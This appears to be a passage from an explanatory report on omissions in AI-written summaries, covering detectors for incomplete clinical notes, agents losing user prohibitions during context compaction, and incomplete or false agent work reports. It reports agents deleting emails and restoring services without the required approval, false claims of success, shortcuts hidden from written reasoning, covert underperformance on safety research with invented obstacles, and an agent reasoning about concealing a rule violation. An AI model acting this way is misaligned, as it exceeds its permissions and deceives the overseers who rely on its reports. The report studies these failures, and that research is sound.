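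On a held-out part of the benchmark, the final rule, which checks critical facts, caught 20.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the same verdicts into a completeness score and flagging notes below a threshold caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact in 38 barely changes an average. Clean notes averaged 0.953, and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. Averaging hides a reversed sentence in a long summary in much the same way.

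It is hard to make the rule more sensitive without causing more false alarms. Also flagging notes that lack supporting facts would raise detection to 59.0%, but false alarms would rise to 35.7% because good notes often leave such facts out.

To find out which part of the design helps, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked it for one overall score. Its paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which skips the grading and gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786 with the checker's reasoning switched off. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, and most of the rest seems to come from judging each fact separately.

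### The same procedure in one prompt

The second detector is the list-then-check prompt from the earlier automatic search, which performed no better than chance with reasoning off. The prompt also asks the judge to check the note's claims against the transcript and includes a warning that a vague mention can hide missing information. For example, a note may include "referral made" but omit that the referral was urgent.

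Fox and colleagues reran the same prompt with high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens instead of 1,024. The judge scores each note from 0 to 10, and the rule flags any score below 10. A majority vote over three runs caught 108 of the 293 notes with an omission (36.9%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 112 clean notes (6.2%). It caught 58.9% of the critical omissions.

Extra reasoning helped the fact-listing prompt more than it helped any other prompt tested, raising paired discrimination from 0.546 to 0.669. But the plain completeness prompt did just as well with the same budget, so the instruction to list facts may not be what makes the fact-listing prompt work. The fact-listing prompt's practical advantage is that it gives nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, which makes a simple threshold possible. Nobody checked whether the plain prompt does the same.

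One run of the prompt costs $0.046 per note, while the pipeline costs $0.45. However, the prompt's 36.9% comes from three runs, which would cost about $0.14. A single run caught 38.6% to 41.0% of omissions, with false-alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%. The pipeline's cost also falls to $0.14 per note if a company checks about four notes against the same transcript, because the first two steps run only once. Grading the facts accounts for 71% of the pipeline's full $0.45 cost.

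The two methods also differ on invented or altered facts, where the single prompt scored 0.978 in paired discrimination and the pipeline's completeness score reached only 0.661. An invented diagnosis doesn't remove any of the listed facts from the summary, so a hospital using the pipeline would still need a separate faithfulness check.

### Whether the benchmark favours the pipeline

Fox and colleagues used the same Claude model to list facts from transcripts for both the benchmark and the pipeline. The GPT model that audits the pipeline's facts also helped to verify the benchmark. The pipeline might therefore do well because the facts it treats as important match the answer key, rather than because it is good at finding omissions that would matter to a clinician.

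A deliberately simple rival method, which used its own prompts and a different model to list the facts, scored 0.801 on the held-out pairs, level with the best run of the cheaper pipeline. This is the best evidence that the result is unlikely to depend on shared prompts or a shared model. But the rival method also lists facts from the transcript, so it can't show that fact lists match clinicians' judgment. It listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of clean notes under its natural rule, which shows how much the choice of facts matters.

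A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician is one of the researchers and helped design the test. A similar limit applies to the extraction step, which recovered the researchers' fact lists almost perfectly, because the same team wrote those lists.

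The objection still partly stands because no independent clinician has confirmed that doctors would object to the planted omissions. Fox and colleagues call this the study's main unresolved question.

### Facts that survive under another heading

Neither method can detect a fact that is missing from its main place in the note but still appears elsewhere, as in 57 of the benchmark's notes. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

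The instructions partly explain this. In the cheaper version of the pipeline, the checker must accept a fact that appears in an unexpected section. Under the single prompt, the judge must not penalise a note for recording a fact only once. A judge that follows these instructions should pass most of the 57 notes. Without these notes, the detection rate would be 30.5% (72 of 236) for the pipeline and 44.1% (104 of 236) for the prompt.

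Fox and colleagues suggest catching such cases by checking each section of a note separately, so that the task would become finding misplaced facts. The approach looks promising because the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases they built, but they have not tested it.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 notes

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes and 150 of them have a material omission, close to the 15.4% in the audit of three commercial scribes. At the benchmark rates, the pipeline would produce

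$$0.246 \times 150 \approx 37 \text{ correct flags}, \qquad 0.027 \times 850 \approx 23 \text{ false alarms}$$

and miss the other 113 omissions. The table gives the same calculation for the single prompt, and for both methods at the rates Fox and colleagues measured on real notes from those scribes. A flag counts as correct if the note has an omission, even if something else in the note triggered the flag.

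| Method | Rates from | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags correct | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Benchmark | 37 | 23 | 62% | 113 |
| Single prompt | Benchmark | 55 | 53 | 51% | 95 |
| Pipeline | Real notes | 78 | 190 | 29% | 72 |
| Single prompt | Real notes | 128 | 376 | 25% | 22 |
| Single prompt, new threshold | Real notes | 48 | 44 | 52% | 102 |

At the benchmark rates, a flag from either method is worth following up, because a flagged note is more likely to have an omission than the average note, which has a 15% chance. But a note that passes is not much safer than average. An omission would remain in 12% of the 940 notes the pipeline would pass and 11% of the 892 the prompt would pass. The false-alarm figures are rough because they are based on few clean notes. The 95% range for the pipeline's false-alarm rate is 0.9% to 7.6%, which means 8 to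 65 false alarms in this example.

The thresholds did not carry over to real notes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error. In one run, the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out much more than benchmark notes, which are nearly complete except for the planted error. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts in a real note and 1.1 in a benchmark note. The single prompt gave a perfect 10 to at least 90% of clean benchmark notes in each run, but to only 56% of the real notes with no confirmed error.

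Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions. The audit that cleared the notes used AI models, which may have missed omissions, and applied a strict standard for what counted as an error.

When the researchers changed the single prompt's rule to flag only scores below 8, the prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, about as many omissions as the best ordinary judge caught, with half the false alarms. But they chose the threshold using the same notes, so the prompt would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Under the original rule, its false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital would have to set the threshold using checked notes from its own scribe. Nobody has adjusted the pipeline's rule for real notes.

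The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 real notes with a confirmed omission. In 34 of those 45, it also identified a missing fact that matched the confirmed one, based on a rough comparison of wording. A reviewer who has to check 268 flagged notes out of 1,000 will get through them faster if each flag includes the fact that may be missing.

### Changing the source

In COVERAGE-TRACE, Karkehabadi and colleagues check whether a summary includes a fact by changing that fact in the source, keeping the summary the same, and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes. The likelihood should drop if the summary states the fact and change little if the summary omits it. They do not ask a model whether the fact is in the summary.

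A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so it can score an existing summary without writing one. Let the summary $S$ have tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$, and let $X$ be the source. The average log-likelihood is

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Dividing by $T$ stops long summaries from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. If $X^{(1)}, \dots, X^{(K)}$ are versions of the source with different replacements for the same fact, the average fall is

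$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X^{(k)})\right]$$

A small $\bar{\Delta}$ suggests that the summary omits the fact.

In one example, a speaker says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary repeats the figure and another says "a large share". The researchers replaced "three quarters" in the source with "two thirds", "one half" and "one third". The average log-likelihood fell by 0.081 more for the summary with the figure than for the other. That is a difference of about 8% in the probability of each token, which would compound to a factor of about 11 over a 30-token summary.

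The test set has 80 pairs of summaries from meeting transcripts. In each pair, one summary states a chosen fact, and a small edit removes it from the other. Besides the qualifiers, the facts include 24 reasons for decisions and 20 quantities. With up to three replacements per fact, COVERAGE-TRACE had an AUROC between 0.764 and 0.825 across four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The best method that only compared texts, an entailment model, reached 0.640. Several of the other methods were the researchers' own adaptations of existing tools, so the results don't show how COVERAGE-TRACE compares with the originals.

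The result depends on changing the right fact. Replacements meant for other examples lowered the AUROC to between 0.533 and 0.553, and deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to 0.5. Deleting the target fact worked about as well as replacing it once, so writing a plausible replacement may not be necessary.

Much of the signal seems to come from wording. A summary that copies a phrase from the source becomes less likely when that phrase is changed in the source, even if the meaning stays the same. In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source ranked the two summaries correctly, but changing it to "straightforward", which should have had no effect, reversed the order. Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of such paraphrases to correct for this. On the 76 pairs with a usable paraphrase, the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, no better than the entailment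 model's 0.640 on the full set. This is a serious weakness for clinical notes, which routinely turn a patient's words into medical language.

An automatic check found construction defects in 12 of the pairs, although removing these changed the results little. Some of the supposed omissions are only vaguer or different wordings, such as "online access" for "the internet". A method that does well on these pairs might do worse, or better, when a summary omits a whole warning.

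COVERAGE-TRACE also needs a list of facts to test, so it could replace only the checking step of a pipeline. Checking 38 facts with three replacements each would require scoring the same note 115 times, once with the original source and 114 times with altered ones. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

The method might also find reversals. Suppose the letter says "She should not take ibuprofen" and the summary says that she should. Removing "not" from the letter should make the summary more likely, giving a negative $\bar{\Delta}$. An omission should give a value close to zero. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test this, and the effect of wording could easily obscure the difference.

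## AI agents that lose a prohibition when they summarise their own history

Some summaries are read only by the AI agent that wrote them. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task with tools such as a mailbox or a code editor. When a task runs long, the agent summarises its history and continues from the summary, so it loses any rule the summary leaves out.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue told it to stop several times, then had to run to the computer to shut it down. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she explains that the instruction had worked on a small test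 inbox, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger a summary of the agent's history: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

This is Yue's diagnosis, and it may be incomplete. Windows Central reports that she had deleted the instructions telling the agent to be proactive but thought she might have missed something. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after new messages such as "Stop don't do anything". *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that speakers debated the case at Mobile World Congress, a technology trade fair. Researchers have since reproduced the failure in controlled tests.

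### How compaction works

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. During a long task, messages, tool outputs and the model's own reasoning gradually fill this window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual solution, context compaction:

1. The software that runs the agent counts the tokens in use and starts a compaction near the limit, typically at 90% to 95% of the window.
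2. It asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far.
3. It discards the old history and starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to continue.

The agent can recover most of its progress even from a poor summary. If it was writing a program, it can reopen the code files on disk. But a rule that the user stated once in the conversation isn't saved anywhere else, so the agent keeps it only if the summary includes it. The next summary is based on this one, so an omitted rule will be missing from that one too unless the user repeats it.

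### Rules lost in coding tasks

Salle and colleagues measured these losses on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild an existing program that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The instructions for each summary explicitly told the model to keep constraints that should persist.

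The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The table shows each model's average per summary.

| Model | All three missing | At least one missing | Rules missing (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Claude Sonnet 5 checked the summaries. One of the researchers labelled 110 of them without seeing its verdicts and mostly agreed (kappa between 0.80 and 0.96). Where they disagreed, Claude Sonnet 5 was usually more lenient, so the real losses may be slightly larger.

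The first summary kept about 69% of the rules, and later ones dropped a smaller share on average. If each had kept 69% of what remained, only about 3% of the rules would have been left after ten summaries, but 36% were. A rule that survives the first compaction therefore seems more likely to survive the next. The mix of models may also explain part of the increase in losses over time. At the lowest threshold tested, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its history about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5 times, so the later summaries come mostly from models that drop more rules.

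Ordinary benchmark scores do not show this loss. Making Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compact their history more often had no measurable effect on their task performance. When the researchers scored every rule-breaking run as zero, scores did fall as compactions increased, but runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more chances to break a rule.

Users give instructions throughout a session, so Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between people and coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept them.

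The summaries kept about 81% of the constraints, but the rate depended heavily on the type of constraint. They lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, compared with 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could do or change, such as leaving a particular file alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge, the overall loss rate was higher (24.5%), but the broad pattern was the same.

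Of the 51 constraints that were lost, the summaries omitted 48 and contradicted only 3. They rarely reversed a prohibition, whatever difficulty models have with "not" in questions.

Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task. An agent has to know which feature to build next, but it can keep building without knowing that it should have stopped for a review.

### Why one study found 17% and another 81%

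In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that only 17% of constraints survived compaction. Salle and colleagues, who call the test COMPINT (it is now named CONPACT), illustrate the result with a rule against deleting emails without confirmation. But the 17% is an average over 15 constraints of five types, including preferences and rules about answer format.

The set-ups differ in several ways:

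| | CONPACT | SWE-chat sessions |
|---|---|---|
| History | About 100,000 tokens, often joined from separate conversations | Real coding sessions |
| Constraints | Written by researchers and inserted once, in the first message | Stated by users at any point before the compaction |
| Type of constraint | How to carry out a task | Also what to build |
| Summaries written by | Mostly open models | Models that people were using in Claude Code |
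| Share kept | 17% | 81% |

The artificial histories probably made the rules easier to lose. CONPACT's chat histories join an average of 128 conversations, so a model could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date. Placing the rule at the top also made it harder to keep, because most of the models kept more of the rules that appeared near the end. Longer histories made rules easier to lose too. In one set, the better models kept about 90% of the rules when the history was only 10,000 tokens long.

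Artificial histories explain at most part of the loss. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in software issue reports, using the histories of agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

The 81% survival rate overstates how often prohibitions survive, because more than a third of the constraints described what to build. The rate was about 64% for instructions on how to work and limits on what to change.

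The choice of model may matter more than any of these factors. On ProgramBench, which also states its rules once at the start, the average summary kept 83% of the rules with Claude Opus 4.6, 41% with GPT-5.4 and 9% with GPT-5.3-Codex, so neither 17% nor 81% is a general survival rate. Instructions about how to work had the lowest survival rate in CONPACT too.

### What agents do after losing a rule

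Wang and colleagues recreated the inbox incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had to suggest deletions but not make any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the researchers sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

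Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions may have persisted because some summaries had also changed the task. In Wang and colleagues' example, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent put five models in simulated workplaces. They varied whether the agent's context contained the rules and whether the agent had a tool it could use to break them. Every task had a permitted solution.

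| Rules in the context | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

A further test compared three versions of the history in four kinds of task, with 100 runs for each version. Agents never broke the rules when they had the full history or a summary that kept the rules, but they broke them in 87% of runs when the summary left them out. In one task, an agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a faulty service and then wait for a manager's approval. The summary kept the goal and the version to restore but omitted the need for approval, and the agent restored the service without it.

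The researchers removed the rules deliberately, so the 87% does not show how often agents lose them. The four tasks also had the highest violation rates in an earlier test of ten. Across all ten, the rate was 62%, ranging from 30% for Tencent's own model to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. These figures measure how often an agent takes a risky action when nothing in its context forbids it, not how often it knowingly disobeys a rule. Comparison with the summary that kept the rules shows that shortening the history did no harm in itself.

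In ordinary use, a lost rule often has no consequences. Half of the 48 constraints missing from the SWE-chat summaries never became relevant again. Of the 24 that did, agents violated 7 (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 (19%) that the summaries had kept. At the lower rate, agents would have violated 4 or 5 of the missing constraints, so the losses may account for two or three extra violations in 44 sessions. Salle and colleagues note that the difference could be due to chance. The gap was largest for instructions on how to work, where agents violated 4 of 7 missing ones and 3 of 19 kept ones, but these numbers are very small.

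On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it, a difference that could again be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction, so a summary could not have caused that violation.

The risk depends on how often summaries keep the prohibition and on what it forbids. Losing a prohibition matters most when the forbidden action is easy, seems to advance the task and can't be undone, as with deleting emails.

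### A filter that can only delete

A faithfulness check would not restore a missing rule. An inbox summary that leaves out the instruction to wait can still get a perfect score, just like the discharge summary that leaves out the ibuprofen warning.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) presents a filter for agents that works much like a faithfulness check. It splits each summary into entries and retrieves related passages from the tool outputs. A judge model then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The filter deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

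Let $\widetilde{M}$ be the summary that the model writes, $M$ the version that the agent receives, and $\mathcal{B}(\cdot)$ the set of entries in a summary. The filter has to satisfy

$$\mathcal{B}(M) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(\widetilde{M})$$

The filtered summary contains only entries from the original summary, so any rule missing from the original is missing from the filtered version too.

The filter does address a real problem. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them the agent was following a specific entry in its summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the tool outputs and another 3 contradicted them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the filter raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts from 64% to 73%. The other three combinations of model and benchmark gained 2 to 7 percentage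 points.

In one of the corrected errors, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave out the line about meditation, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no". The agent failed in two of three attempts without the filter and succeeded in all three with it.

This correction worked because the software in Min and Chen's tests never compacts the task instructions, so the user's original request stayed in the context and the agent could reread it after the filter removed a bad entry. An agent that has lost the only copy of an instruction can't recover it this way.

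The filter might even delete a rule that the summary had kept if it were used unchanged in a longer conversation, because it accepts only tool outputs and the previous summary as sources, and a rule like Yue's comes from a user's message. Min and Chen acknowledge that earlier user messages would need to count as sources too, but they did not test this. In one of their tasks, the filter removed a correct note about who should receive a text message. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the task instructions, but another model, MiniMax-M3, failed in two of three attempts.

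A faithfulness check could still catch some of the errors that accompany a lost rule. For example, it could flag the inbox summary that changed "suggest deletions" to "delete", because the conversation did not support that claim. Removing the claim would make the agent's task less misleading, but the summary would still lack the instruction to wait.

### Carrying the rule forward

The simplest remedy is for the software to store the user's rules separately, word for word, and add them to the context after every compaction. Exact wording matters because a paraphrase such as "the user wants suggestions" could lose the condition "until I tell you to". Ying and colleagues likewise recommend treating permissions, prohibitions and approval requirements as information that compaction can't remove.

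OpenClaw already has a place for such rules, the agent's MEMORY.md file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the file's contents effectively survive compaction, unlike an instruction given only in the chat. After the incident, the agent added Yue's rule to its memory.

To find the rules in a long conversation, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any rules to a separate list. The software then attached the list to the summary. The table compares compliance rates for the summary with and without the list. Compliance is the share of test questions on which a model chose the option that obeyed the rule. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

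| Type of session | Rules kept, summary alone | Rules kept, with list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with tools | 12% | 94% | 54% | 96% |
| Online research | 5% | 95% | 54% | 96% |
| Chat | 1% | 90% | 54% | 93% |

The survival rates for the summary alone are below the overall 17%, probably because these averages leave out GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the summarisers.

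Asking for a better summary was much less effective. Even with a prompt aimed at constraints, the summaries kept fewer than 40% of them in the chat sessions. Users can help a little by stressing a rule. In one comparison, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised the share kept from 24% to 38%.

Saving the full history to a file may not be enough either, because an agent whose summary omits a rule has little reason to search old messages for it. Salle and colleagues found no improvement in task scores when they saved the history this way, but they do not report whether agents used the file to recover lost rules.

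A separate list can be incomplete or out of date. The small model missed between 5% and 10% of the rules. Copying every user message would avoid that, but it would take up space that compaction is meant to free. The list also has to record changes. If Yue later approves the deletions, an agent that sees only "don't action until I tell you to" may keep waiting. An approval for one batch of emails should also not cover the next.

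An agent can break a rule even when the rule is still in its context, as the deletions after the repeated instruction show. For actions that can't be undone, such as deletion, a safer design is a tool that won't run until the user confirms, whatever the summary contains.

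## What AI systems leave out when they report on their own work

AI agents also write summaries for the people who supervise them. When a coding agent finishes a task, its user may read little besides the final message. That message summarises the record of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results it got. To judge whether the message is faithful and complete, an evaluator compares it with that record.

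*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an important omission by an agent fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent noticed that on some sites, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Its progress reports did not explain this risk, so only someone who read the full record could find out what triggered the error.

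### How much of the record reaches the reader

Xu and colleagues at Tencent measured such gaps on 37 programming tasks. In each task, an agent investigated a bug, fixed it, tested the fix and assessed the remaining risks, reporting after every stage. A model turned facts from the full record into 4,799 questions, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did, then tried to answer them from different material. The researchers also asked the agent the same questions.

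| Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |
| The agent, asked directly | 93.6% |

Many of the questions concern details that a supervisor might not need. But on 125 questions that two models independently judged relevant to supervision, answers based on the reports still scored 55.3%, compared with 91.4% for answers based on the full record. No person checked those judgements. The tasks were also not a random sample, and difficult ones were underrepresented.

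Reports often mentioned a fact but gave too little detail to be useful. Two people reviewed a sample of the facts that readers could not recover. They estimated that vague mentions accounted for 55% to 59% of the gap, and facts missing altogether for 34% to 42%. Adding supporting evidence from the record raised scores by 19 points, but adding only a bare mention of a fact did not improve them. The researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence, so an agent would probably gain less. Still, a completeness check that accepts any mention of a fact would miss much of the problem.

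Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that reports referred to only 9.4% of the logged actions in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding conversations. This figure sounds worse than it is because their method matches each claim to at most one action. The typical session had 59 actions and four claims, so even a perfect report of that length would cover only about 7% of the actions. Users also don't need to know about every file the agent opened.

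Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak sign that the work needs correcting.

### False claims of success

Reports also contain false claims, which usually make the work sound more successful than it was. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the records and found that 37% had at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

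One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another ran a tool that checks code for errors, but kept only the line of output showing that 236 files were checked and no fixes applied. It had discarded the part that would have listed any errors, and this omission led it to falsely report "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

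*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, suggests that admissions of failure are more reliable than claims of success. Nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine described the work as complete. There were no conflicts in the 21 reports that described partial completion or failure.

One of the nine reports, by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stated that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, although one of them had scored 36 and 22. The report also left out four results that the agent had recorded as having got worse in the version it delivered.

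In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied how often agents claim success after failing. In simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families, agents claimed success in their last message in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. For example, an agent might confirm a $686 refund that does not appear in the database.

The rate of false claims was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the lower rate, but only telecom tasks had it, so other differences between the tasks could be the cause. Older coding agents that explicitly reported success or failure claimed success in 76% of their failed runs.

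AI judges had trouble detecting these false claims. No combination of judge and prompt that Advani tried on the customer-service conversations had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. Confident closing messages made the judges more likely to conclude that the agent had succeeded.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim with the record, guided by a list of common types of error. This detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when the same model was simply asked to find them. It wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful claims. It does not check for omissions.

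### Shortcuts missing from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can check it for signs of problems. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that GPT-4o could use another model's reasoning to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The paper did not settle whether written reasoning omits significant parts of how the model reached its answer.

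Training can make such omissions more common. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during this small run, which was not part of any production model. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

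Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in proportion to the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking more shortcuts than before and hiding four times as many. Google could tell because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Hacking-related terms had fallen by 61% and admitted shortcuts by about 10%, so a team that tracked only one of these measures would have thought the model was improving.

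Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

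### Doing less work without saying so

A model can also fail to disclose that it did less than it could have. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities research, and it did not disclose the difference. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

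OpenAI staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and the company's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. Comparing a model's report with the record might expose an invented obstacle, but a faithfulness check would not reveal an abandoned solution that the report left out.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. After a refusal, the researchers would at least have known why the work was unfinished. Without one, they could wrongly conclude that a safety method doesn't work, when in fact the model had not properly tried it.

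### Compression, poor judgement or concealment

A report can omit an important fact for at least three reasons. The agent may have run out of space (compression), used the space for less important facts (poor judgement), or left the fact out to keep the reader from knowing it (concealment). The table lists four tests that could help tell these causes apart, with the result each cause should tend to produce. None of these studies ran all four tests.

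| Test | Compression | Poor judgement | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a longer report | The fact appears | The fact may appear, among trivial ones | The fact stays out |
| Ask about the fact directly | The agent answers | The agent answers | The agent may deny it or evade the question |
| Compare good and bad news of equal importance | Similar losses | Similar losses | More bad news is missing |
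| Tell the agent that someone will check the log | Little change | Little change | More disclosure |

Compression cannot explain the whole gap that Xu and colleagues found. When a model rewrote a set of reports using the full record, without making them longer, scores rose by about 8 points, so the original reports had evidently used some of their space poorly.

In another experiment, the researchers added summaries to the original reports. On questions where the reports alone scored 2%, adding an ordinary summary raised the score to 3%. A summary aimed at the kinds of fact that reports usually omit raised it to 11% at about the same length, and to 60% when allowed to be nearly four times as long. Both the length limit and the guidance on what to include therefore seem to matter.

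The agent's score of 93.6% on direct questions is evidence against concealment in most of these cases, but it isn't proof, because an agent could leave out a fact hoping nobody asks and still answer truthfully if someone does. A supervisor who doesn't know about the password risk also has no reason to ask about it.

Reports can omit bad news for reasons other than concealment. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions it took. They suggest that the model may have learned to tell a coherent story, or may base its summary on the plan, but their data cannot establish the cause. Google's accidental penalty could likewise have taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts without the model planning to hide them.

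Evidence of concealment is stronger when a model's reasoning includes both the omitted fact and discussion of hiding it. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes such a case in an agent from an official tutorial. In its reasoning after an unexpected tool response, the model identified a rule and a way to comply with it. It broke the rule anyway, reasoned about concealing this, and left the violation out of its answer to the user. This is only one example, and a model could still be concealing something when no such reasoning appears, since training can remove that reasoning.

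Compression probably does not explain why GPT-6 Astra left out that it had not fully attempted a task, because saying so would have taken one sentence. The obstacles it invented also fit concealment better than poor judgement. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the gap, which grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

### Training models to disclose

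OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, have tried to train models to be more open. According to The Decoder, they taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles, including "no covert actions" and "proactive transparency". They then measured covert actions, such as lying, withholding information, breaking rules and deliberately underperforming.

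Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that covert actions became about 30 times rarer, although some serious failures remained. The models often realised they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. The test also counted omissions together with lies and broken rules, so the result doesn't show how much more complete the models' reports became.

Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding a model only for avoiding false claims encourages it to leave things out. In one of their examples, an agent reported adding a tooltip (a short pop-up explanation) in seven places, but it had not finished one of them. Deleting the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the completed work. A better correction would list the finished places and point out the unfinished one.

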